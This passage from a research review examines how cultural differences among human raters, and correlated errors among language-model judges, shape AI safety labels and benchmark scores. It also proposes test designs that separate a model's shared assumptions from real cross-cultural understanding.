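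Calling these items wrongly labeled safe also assumes that the objecting group is right. Most people in a traditional society may find the comment about the Catholic Church offensive, but a developer who blocked it everywhere would suppress criticism of a powerful institution. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that rates an item unsafe could lead to censorship and needless refusals.

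### Can a model stand in for the missing raters?

Recruiting people from every cultural group is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict each group's majority label. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on labels from DICES, CREHate and D3CODE. They also gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano a description of each value group and asked them to answer as a rater from that group.

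They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of unsafe items that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p ÷ (p + 1), where p is the share of items that are unsafe. In DICES, where few conversations are unsafe, that score is only 0.22 for the American labels and 0.37 for the Indian ones. In D3CODE, it is between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the group.

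The models beat this crude strategy on DICES and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three with raters from all four groups. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't replace human raters from different cultures. That is reasonable advice for these models, but all four were small or lightweight, and the two prompted ones used low reasoning effort. A stronger model might do better, and so might a model asked about Indians instead of people with "traditional, survival" values. The labels are also noisy where a group had only a few raters, so even a perfect model of each culture would predict some of them wrongly.

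Models were more useful for finding items that people from different cultures would disagree about. The researchers trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish 485 culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from 485 that every group considered safe. DeBERTa scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every comment. Only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant.

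Even a weak filter can save some money. If a model catches 72% of the sensitive (disputed) comments in D3CODE and wrongly flags 28% of the rest, roughly 24% of the comments it flags would be sensitive, compared with about 11% of the whole dataset. People checking the flagged comments would therefore find disputed ones about twice as often as in a random sample. But the trained models didn't transfer well to CREHate or DICES, so a developer would probably need varied human ratings of similar material before the filter worked.

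### People within a group also disagree

Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that raters' moral values and past rating behavior predict their labels better than demographic groups do. Data on values and past ratings is expensive to collect, which is one reason to recruit raters by country instead.

D3CODE shows that raters from the same region can agree little with one another. On a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect agreement, North American raters scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with raters elsewhere. Raters from the region that includes China scored 0.09 in both comparisons. Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many contested comments, which lowers these scores.

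They also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Raters in one group, who had relatively low scores on most values, agreed with each other more than raters in any region did, at 0.18. But agreement within another group was only 0.07, lower than its agreement with outsiders. Grouping raters by values therefore isn't always better than grouping them by region.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 AI prompts for harmfulness. Prompt characteristics, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits, which didn't include country, explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Adapting models to each individual made them better at predicting that person's ratings.

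Whether individual differences matter more than cultural ones depends on the size of the panel. In the PRISM data, individual strictness and leftover variation have a combined variance of about 349. With five raters, the average rating would have a standard error of 8.4 points (√(349 ÷ 5)), larger than the 4.7-point difference between Latin American and English-speaking raters. With 40 raters, the standard error would be 3.0 points. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, so in those projects the choice of individuals may matter more than the choice of country.

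### Three psychiatrists

Raters can disagree even when they share a profession. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' reliability on the eight qualities they rated ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers typically want.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about ADHD. Their disagreements were also systematic, with one rater averaging up to 1.69 points higher than another on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different approaches to treatment, which emphasized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Averaging their ratings can produce a score that none of them would defend, such as a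 3 when one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession disagrees. Reliability also depends on how much the replies vary in quality, so if nearly all of them were competent, even small differences of opinion would produce a low score. But that wouldn't explain the gap of 1.69 points. The study is good evidence that similar training doesn't guarantee similar safety labels, and that disagreement between raters from two countries needn't be cultural.

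### When disagreement is information

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements between raters by cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. Some raters misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's question instead of the model's reply. This calls for better instructions or quality checks. Sometimes the rules are ambiguous, and the developers have to clarify them. For example, a ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Other raters understand both the task and the rules but have different values, so the developers have to decide whose judgment should count.

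A majority vote doesn't show whether raters disagreed because of random error, a misunderstanding or different values. Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each rater's past labels to find out which features of a text, such as a mention of weapons, lead that person to call it unsafe. If a rater's labels follow such a pattern, the disagreement is less likely to be random. But a consistent pattern can also come from a misunderstanding, so it doesn't prove a difference in values.

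The labels in these datasets contain both noise and information. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who rated the 350 conversations because of low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In DIVE, 28 raters marked an image generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent. Wang and colleagues quote comments that people would mistake the paint for blood, so the raters disagreed partly about what the picture showed. For the Australian slur, though, the Australians' labels contained information that American raters may have lacked.

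Random errors in labels can look like cultural differences. In D3CODE, raters from North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. All the comments were in English, so North Americans probably understood them at least as well as the other raters did. Raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead, which would lower their agreement with everyone.

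More precise questions can also help. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a newer benchmark, has raters in several Asian countries judge separately whether a reply is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate, so they can mark a reply as rude but harmless. Its local panels can still be narrow. All the raters in its Hindi-language group were Hindu, so their labels can't show what Hindi-speaking Muslims would find offensive.

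Benchmark developers often treat disagreement among raters as a problem to solve before they publish. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a developer who worked on mental health describes holding many training sessions in which expert raters discussed their views as a group until their labels were reliable enough. Such discussions can correct misunderstandings, but they can also lead raters to adopt one another's standards.

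## Language models as judges of language models

Developers often have a second language model grade a model's answers because it is faster and cheaper than using people. These judges score benchmarks and produce labels for training new models. A judge has usually been trained on much the same text as the model it grades, so the two may share even more assumptions than a model and its American raters do.

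### How a judge marks its own mistakes correct

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also match more than 33% of the time. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies.

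The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. When the judge model has a question wrong, it marks other models correct if they made the same mistake and wrong if they gave the right answer.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades two models, one weaker than itself and one stronger. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

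| Questions out of 100 | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 78 |

The judge shrinks the true gap of 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones. This is awkward for developers, who most want to grade models that are better than existing ones.

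The problem is probably smaller for open-ended work than the experiment suggests, because a judge that reads a whole answer can sometimes recognize a good argument that it wouldn't have produced itself.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about 2.2 effective votes. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

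Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but made their errors independently. The table compares the real panel's majority vote with that simulation.

| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Accuracy if independent | Shortfall (points) | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 | 84.2% |
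| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when unanimous, the panel was wrong 9% of the time.

Some of this overlap comes from the items themselves. Kohli estimated that ten human labels, drawn at random for each item, were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, because people also tend to miss the majority answer on the same ambiguous items. An "error" here only means disagreeing with most of the 100 people, and the minority reading of an ambiguous item may be reasonable. But the models shared minority readings with one another much more than people did. A panel of models grading another model could therefore approve an interpretation that most people would reject.

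*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two replies. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206. By the formula for the effective number of raters, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Three much stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 92% of the time on a subset of the same data, compared with 63% for the ten judges. But the errors of the three had a correlation of .56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

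Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that correlation, since good judges will all be marked wrong on an item with the wrong label. Suppose three judges err independently on 6% of items, and 2% of the labels are wrong. Their measured errors would then have a correlation of about .21. This is well below .56, so the judges probably share real mistakes too. However, a small effective number of judges doesn't by itself make a panel inaccurate.

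The dependence also makes comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. In simulated comparisons for one category of questions, the ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of replies. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant winner in 79% of the comparisons, while treating each pair as one observation produced one in 52%.

### Why more judges and better voting rules help little

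The errors of Kohli's judges had an average correlation of .39 on MNLI, which limits any panel of similar models, however large, to 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 effective votes. Five judges already provided almost 2. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, because the two with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

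A voting rule can give more weight to better judges, but no weighting can correct an item that every judge gets wrong. The best stable rule Kohli tested closed only 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges err independently. The Dawid–Skene rule, much like cultural consensus theory, infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes and assumes independent errors. On MNLI it reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, perhaps because it treated agreement on errors as evidence of reliability.

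Judges that work quite differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where the classifiers were most confidently wrong, more than 85% of the language models' verdicts repeated the classifier's error. About half would have done so if the errors had been independent.

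Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent, but this helps little if the weak judges make many more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

### Where model judges match people well

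Model judges still agree closely with people on some tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on Judge-Bench, a collection of 20 datasets. GPT-4o reached a kappa of .84 with people on whether replies followed instructions, and its scores for the steps of mathematical solutions had a rank correlation of .82 with people's scores. Its ratings of recipe quality had a correlation of .78 with the human group's ratings, compared with .65 for a typical individual rater.

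Shared cultural assumptions are unlikely to explain the result in mathematics, since the validity of a step in a proof does not depend on culture. A developer who uses a judge for such tasks has little reason to recruit raters from more countries.

The models did worst on safety. On the 990 DICES conversations that people in the United States and India rated, GPT-4o's kappa was −.24, so it agreed with people less than chance would predict. The other leading models also scored below zero, which suggests that models and people understood the question differently. Newer models may do better, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to check a judge on each one.

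Language models can also judge cultural material well when they have a written standard to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges decided whether answers fit a documented cultural norm, and about 86% of human labels matched theirs. *CURE* (2025) reports a kappa of .79 between its judge and trained annotators on whether answers about culture were correct. But checking an answer against a stated norm is easier than knowing the norm, and neither figure shows whether people in the society would accept the norm as written.

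### How much of the shared error is cultural?

The studies of correlated errors mostly used school-style questions, inferences between sentences and comparisons of replies. They show that models make the same mistakes but not why. Culture, ambiguous wording, similar training methods and flawed answer keys could all contribute. Studies that compare model judges with raters from several societies are more informative about the role of culture.

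The largest of these studies is *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers from 62 communities wrote riddles about local history, food, politics and everyday life, and native speakers from most of these communities graded models' answers. Two language models acting as judges, one from Google and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed with the speakers about as well as the speakers agreed with each other, with kappas of around .80 in both cases.

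The judges had each riddle's reference answer, which helped them less with unexpected correct answers than with ordinary ones. They rejected 25% to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of those that speakers had simply marked correct. The two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Their agreement with speakers ranged from .65 for Swahili to .98 for Catalan and Belarusian, but people's agreement with each other also varied widely, so the range doesn't measure only the judges' knowledge.

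*JuICE* (2026) gave judges no reference answer. Native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in models' stories and advice. In one story, jasmine was a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. No judge found more than 48% of the errors these speakers had marked. The best judges caught many factual mistakes but at most 31% of the places where a text left out essential cultural context.

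Those results suggest that judges lack local knowledge, but not that they apply American standards instead. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility more directly. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters used a 1-to-5 scale to answer questions about 626 images, such as how appealing convenience-store food looked. Americans tend to associate such food with low quality, while people in China often see it as fresh and reliable. The researchers deliberately included many items that divided the two groups, and the groups' average ratings correlated at −.12.

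Six model judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese developers, rated the same images. On American images, their ratings were slightly closer to those of the American raters, with an average error of 0.87 points compared with 1.10 for the Chinese raters. On Chinese images, their ratings were much closer to those of the Chinese raters, with an average error of 0.94 points compared with 1.83 for the American raters. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

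A shared reluctance to give low scores explains much of this. The judges rarely gave a 1 or 2, and the Chinese raters usually gave the higher scores when the two groups disagreed. Asking the judges to answer as Americans reduced the tilt on Chinese images, but five of the six still showed it. Ten raters are too few to represent either country, but a simple preference for American views would have produced the opposite result.

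Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, also found no simple Western pattern. They asked five people in each of 12 countries whether a chatbot showed problems such as stereotyping or encouraging a user's delusions. On four of the 11 questions, most people said yes in some countries and no in others. Four model judges matched the local majority best in countries where people agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria. One would expect this if ordinary disagreement among people limits how well any judge can do.

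Judges from different developers can still fail in the same places. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities score AI-generated illustrated stories for how well they fit local life. Five model judges scored the same stories. The table gives the range of correlations between the judges' scores and each community's average scores.

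| Community | Correlation with community scores |
|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | .82–.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | .67–.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | .50–.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | .39–.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | .26–.40 |

The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as much as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the difference between those two communities. The judges may all lack the same knowledge of Xhosa life. That would be a cultural gap in their training, but it wouldn't be evidence that they judged the stories by American norms.

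None of these studies measures how much of the correlation between the judges' errors comes from culture. They make it likely that some of it does, mostly because the judges are missing the same knowledge and partly because they share scoring habits.

### Correcting a judge with a small trusted sample

A developer can't tell from the judges' votes alone which mistakes the judges share, but a small set of reliable human labels can reveal some of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using such labels (about 100 in its experiments) to estimate the judges' accuracy and error correlations and to choose a voting rule. Choosing a rule brought little benefit. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, the selection method picked plain majority voting every time.

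Trusted labels are more useful for correcting an overall score:

corrected score = judge's score on all items + (people's score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 replies. People then grade a random 100 of them and approve 70, while the judge approves 80 of the same 100. The corrected estimate of the share people would approve is 80% + (70% − 80%), or 70%. This method works even if every available judge has the same bias, because the correction comes from people's grades.

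The judge still adds information. If it disagrees with people on 14 of the 100 replies, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the human labels alone. Getting that precision without the judge would take about 160 human labels. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction method can save more than half of the trusted labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

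The correction also moves the score toward the judgments of whoever supplied the labels. If the 100 trusted labels come from Americans, the corrected score of 70% estimates American approval, so it still reflects any assumptions that Americans share with the judge.

A single correction may not suit several communities either. In Ochieng and colleagues' study, the judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale, while two of the judges scored the Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low. Pooling the two communities' labels would produce a correction that was wrong for both. A separate correction for the AmaXhosa stories would fix only their average score and leave them in the judge's order, which had little to do with the AmaXhosa raters' order.

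## Test designs that separate shared assumptions from understanding

Correcting a judge with local labels makes its scores fairer, but it doesn't show whether a high-scoring model understands other societies or repeats the usual answers of its training population. To find out, researchers need a test on which those two kinds of model would score differently.

### A worked example with 40 items

Suppose people in two societies, Home and Abroad, rate the same 40 behaviors from 0 (never acceptable) to 10 (always acceptable). The societies agree on 20 behaviors, giving ten a 2 and ten an 8. They disagree on the other 20. Home gives ten of these a 7 while Abroad gives them a 3, and the ratings are reversed for the remaining ten.

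Three predictors estimate the ratings, and all get the shared items exactly right. The home copy gives Home's ratings for both societies. The world average gives both societies their mean rating, which is 5 on every disputed item. The tracker partly captures how the societies differ. On 16 disputed items, it puts the societies in the right order but only two points apart, at 6 and 4, about as compressed as the models' estimates in the 90-society test. On the other four, it reverses the order.

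| Average error, in points | Home copy | World average | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 20 shared items | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, 20 disputed items | 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Home, all 40 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Abroad, 20 shared items | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abroad, 20 disputed items | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Abroad, all 40 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Disputed items with the stricter society identified | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

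A developer who tested only with Home's raters would choose the home copy, which does worst Abroad. The shared items can't separate the predictors in either society, so all the differences in the table come from the disputed items. They are clearest in the last row. The home copy and the world average never identify the stricter society because they give both the same estimate. Someone guessing at random would get 16 or more right only 0.6% of the time.

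A test with few disputed items would hide most of this. If only four of the 40 were disputed, the errors Abroad would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.14 points, and even getting all four orderings correct would happen by chance 6% of the time.

Abroad should also be stricter on some of the disputed items and more lenient on others. If it were stricter on all 20, a model could get every ordering right just by assuming that foreigners are strict. In this design, that assumption would get only ten right. Shared items are still useful because they catch a model that invents differences.

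Researchers have to choose the disputed items before they see the models' answers, preferably using different raters from those who supply the answer key. In a small sample, some items will show a large gap by luck, and that gap will shrink when new people answer.

### Baselines that ignore the society

In a real test, researchers can calculate the home copy and the world average from the human ratings. If a model predicts foreign ratings no better than these baselines, its score is no evidence that it has learned how the societies differ.

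An average of neighboring countries' answers is a stronger baseline. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models play respondents from 30 countries answering 42 questions from the European Social Survey. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. The better model, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), had a median correlation of .44. Averaging the real answers from a country's neighbors gave .55 without using a language model. The neighbors' average was also closer to the country's actual answers on 41 of the 42 questions.

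This baseline has an advantage over the model because it uses real answers to the same questions, which the model did not have. It still shows whether the model adds anything to existing surveys.

The choice of measure also affects the correlation. When Wang pooled all countries and questions, Qwen's correlation rose from .44 to .82, because pooling also gave the model credit for differences between questions, such as the length of their scales.

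Another way to find out what a model relies on is to change only the country's name. If the model has learned how people in the named country answer, a false name should move its answers toward theirs. If it doesn't use the name, its answers should stay the same. Wang gave every simulated respondent the wrong country. On questions with an ordinary scale, the correlation between the model's answers and those from the respondents' real countries was .34, compared with .40 when the prompt named no country, so the name did affect the answers. But they matched the falsely named countries hardly any better than the real ones. Other details in the profiles still pointed to the real country, which may have limited the shift, and a larger model might respond differently.

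### Removing names and familiar wording

A story can seem to show cultural knowledge because its hero is called Monsieur Léon and eats croissants. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details reveal. They had 12 models write stories and news items in English, French and Chinese, then collected 4,562 cultural references from the texts, such as foods, holidays and places. A simple classifier identified the original language of a reference 99% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72% after translation into English, and to 56% after the researchers also masked names. Guessing would give 33%.

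Researchers could apply the same masking in a grading test. If local raters find a story convincing only while the names are in place, the model may have learned little more than the names. If they still recognize their society in how the characters treat one another, the model has learned something less superficial. But masking can also remove details that reflect real cultural knowledge, such as which holiday a family would celebrate. The classifier was given only isolated references, so its results are not evidence about plots or manners.

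Researchers can also add clues instead of removing them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) changed only details of a conversation, such as the shopping site (Fnac for France, Flipkart for India and Coupang for South Korea). Models' answers differed more between countries as the clues accumulated. The questions were subjective and had no answer key, so this shows that the clues affected the models' answers, but not that they made the answers more accurate. Measuring accuracy would require local ratings of the same questions.

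Telling the model the local norm makes the test much easier. In *The Culture Within*, when prompts stated a norm that contradicted the documented one, most of the models' responses went against the documented norm. A high score on prompts that include the norm may therefore show only that a model follows what it is told. Rejecting a false norm would be better evidence of knowledge, although accepting a norm that contradicts the documented one isn't always a mistake, since a user's own family may not follow the documented norm.

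### Items and scoring rules from local people

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed AI-generated images of objects from their own culture. The researchers turned these comments into checklists and also had GPT-4o write checklists for the same objects.

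The model's checklist for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user can't see. Its checklist for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, the two checklists largely matched.

If a model scores well on a checklist written by a model but badly on the local one, the high score probably came from shared assumptions. If it scores well on both, shared assumptions are a less likely explanation.

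Local checklists can also hide disagreement. The participants disagreed on 33% of the images, and Johnson and colleagues left out highly contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Applying the checklists by hand reproduced the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the workshop images, but those verdicts had shaped the checklists, so new images and new participants would be a fairer test.

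### Asking people to predict one another

In their follow-up on American norms, Strimling and colleagues had people estimate the average rating, as the models did. The same design could reveal more if it were used across societies.

Suppose researchers ask one group of Turks for their own ratings and use the average as the answer key. Other Turks, a group of Americans and the model then predict that average. If the model predicts disputed items about as well as the Turks do, and much better than the Americans, its predictions draw on knowledge of Turkey that outsiders usually lack. If it makes the same mistakes as the Americans, it has probably learned what Americans believe about Turkey. Wang cites research showing that people can agree on a nation's character traits even when its residents don't have them.

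The two tasks call for different raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes people who are good at detecting a community's beliefs from people who represent those beliefs as members of a representative pool. A few well-informed Turks might predict the average well, but measuring it requires a broad sample.

Tests also shouldn't use people's predictions of public opinion as the answer key. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used data in which Americans had estimated how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb. They asked eleven models the same question, but scored them against people's most common estimate rather than how many people actually agreed. A model that was wrong about public opinion in the same way as Americans would get full credit.

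The human estimates were also inconsistent. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was −0.03, about what chance would produce. The most common estimate was therefore an unreliable target.

Asking people for both their own opinion and a prediction of others' opinions also helps on sensitive topics, where people may hide what they think. Bayesian truth serum, a method that Galarnyk and colleagues describe, encourages honesty by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

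### When the question or the scale changes

Comparing societies' answers to an item works only if the item means the same thing in each society. Translation can change what people are judging, as it did with the World Values Survey's question about casual sex. One check is to give bilingual people one of the two versions at random. If the groups answer differently, the language or wording is probably the cause, since the groups are otherwise alike. Another option is to compare societies that can use the same questionnaire, as Eriksson and colleagues did with Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

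Two societies may also use the rating scale differently. Suppose everyone Abroad in the 40-item example rates one point lower out of habit. Abroad would then seem stricter on all 20 shared items and ten of the disputed ones. A model that had learned only this habit would pick Abroad as stricter every time and match the ratings on three-quarters of the items. Subtracting each society's average rating removes the effect of the habit, but it would also remove a real difference in overall strictness. To tell the two apart, survey researchers sometimes have everyone rate the same few fully described cases, which show how each group uses the scale.

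Models can misread a scale as well. Most of Wang's prompts gave only a range of numbers, without saying what the ends meant. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and on ten of those the numbers ran against the direction of the question. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, its ranking had a correlation of −.82 with the real one. Describing the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem in a follow-up experiment. Without that check, readers could easily have concluded that Qwen had countries' attitudes backwards.

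Even the tone of a prompt can change a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked models ten survey questions to place them on the Inglehart–Welzel map of countries' values. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but barely moved another. Researchers should therefore try several wordings and check that changing the society in the prompt affects a model's answers more than changing the tone does.

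### Who the foreign raters are

Raters recruited online in another country may be younger, more educated and more cosmopolitan than most people there. Suppose the raters in Abroad hold opinions halfway between the two societies, so they rate every disputed item 5. The home copy's error on those items would fall from 4 points to 2. The tracker would miss by 1 point and the world average would appear to have no error, although the tracker would still predict the general population's ratings best.

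If a sample includes some older or rural people, researchers can give their answers more weight. A multilevel model can also separate the effects of age and gender from those of culture. But no statistical adjustment can recover the views of groups missing from the sample. Comparing the sample with a nationally representative survey, as the 90-society study did, can at least show how unusual the sample is.

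A country can also be the wrong unit of comparison. Johnson and colleagues held separate workshops for Kerala and Tamil Nadu, both in India, because residents of one state might not know the other's objects. The consensus analysis that Pothugunta and Lalor used can help check whether a country's people share one set of answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) calculates how closely a model's answers match each European survey participant's, then averages these scores within social groups. Researchers can use this approach to see whether a model that seems to match one country really matches a social group that is common there.

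Small panels, such as the five-rater panels for the hate speech labels, can make societies seem to disagree when they don't. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the American everyday norms test, the average ratings of two societies with identical views would differ by 2 points or more on 22% of items with three raters per society, and on 11% with five. With 40 raters per society, a gap that large would almost never occur.

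### Three recent benchmarks

*Pluralis v0.1*, which tests models that read both text and images, uses some of the best methods for writing test items. Teams in six Asian countries wrote their own prompts, and people translated them. In one prompt, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a gift. In Chinese, the phrase for "giving a clock" sounds like the phrase for "attending a funeral".

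Because each team wrote about local concerns, fewer than 1% of the text-and-image pairs appear in more than one country. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model discourages giving a clock in Taiwan, where it is a bad gift. But a model that discouraged clocks everywhere would also pass, because the benchmark seldom tests the same gift in a country where it would be fine.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, including France, Türkiye and South Korea. Its cultural test hides a local taboo inside an ordinary request, such as a plan that involves throwing away bread in Türkiye. Ten leading models recognized 83% of the taboos when the taboo was the focus of the question, but only 50% when it was an incidental detail. A direct question can therefore make a model seem more culturally aware than it would be in normal use.

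The items are less local than those in Pluralis. A language model with web search proposed the taboos and two native speakers per country chose among them, so taboos the model didn't find couldn't enter the test. Models did best on the American items, recognizing 70% of the taboos, compared with 38% for the Indian items, but the items differed in difficulty as well as culture. Each country was also represented by only one language, so Choi and colleagues can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

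*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) presents AraBehave, a set of 1,623 Arabic prompts on topics where Arab and Western views differ. Most came from conversations that users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot, had flagged as culturally inappropriate. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six models' replies from 1 to 5 and had to explain every rating.

Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, which the researchers helped develop, averaged 3.83, but graders often gave different reasons for rating them low. They objected to a secular or Western framing in 28% of the explanations for Gemini's low ratings, compared with 6% for Fanar's. They cited errors of fact or scripture in 29% of the explanations for Fanar's low ratings, compared with 6% for Gemini's.

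Adding an instruction to answer in line with Arab values raised Gemini's score from 3.92 to 4.57, as estimated by a scoring model trained on the human ratings. Gemini could evidently produce much of what Arab raters wanted but didn't do so by default. A low score from foreign raters can therefore reflect a model's default behavior more than a lack of knowledge.

The benchmarks' agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because the raters judged different things. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

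| Benchmark | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis: Bangladesh, Singapore | Models' replies | 3 | alpha 0.91–1.00 |
| Pluralis: India, Pakistan, Taiwan | Models' replies | 3 | alpha 0.35–0.65 |
| Pluralis: South Korea | Models' replies | 3 | alpha above 0.9 in English, about 0.5 in Korean |
| XL-SafetyBench | Candidate test items | 2 | 93–98% on yes-or-no decisions; weighted kappa 0.49 and 0.50 on ratings |
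| AraBehave | Models' replies | 3 | weighted kappa 0.54; 74% within one point |

The high percentages for XL-SafetyBench aren't corrected for chance, so they may overstate agreement. High agreement in Pluralis doesn't mean that a whole country agrees. For example, Singapore's raters were in Malay and Tamil groups, with none from the country's Chinese majority. In South Korea, people recruited by a company rated the English prompts, while nine of the project's researchers rated the Korean ones, so the lower agreement in Korean could come from the language or the raters.

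Altinisik and colleagues report that all of the 50 replies with the widest disagreement received both a 1 and a 5, which is almost guaranteed when picking the most extreme cases from 9,738 replies. The raters' reasons are more informative. Raters on both sides usually gave coherent ones, and they often disagreed about whether a good answer should take an explicitly Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly. Because the three raters for each reply typically came from different regions, the researchers can't tell whether such a split reflects a difference between countries, such as Egypt and Qatar, or between two individuals.

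None of the three benchmarks had people from clearly different societies rate the same replies. AraBehave could do so fairly easily by having Americans rate translations of its replies. If they gave high ratings to the replies that Arab raters found too secular, that would be direct evidence that an American panel would have missed the problem.
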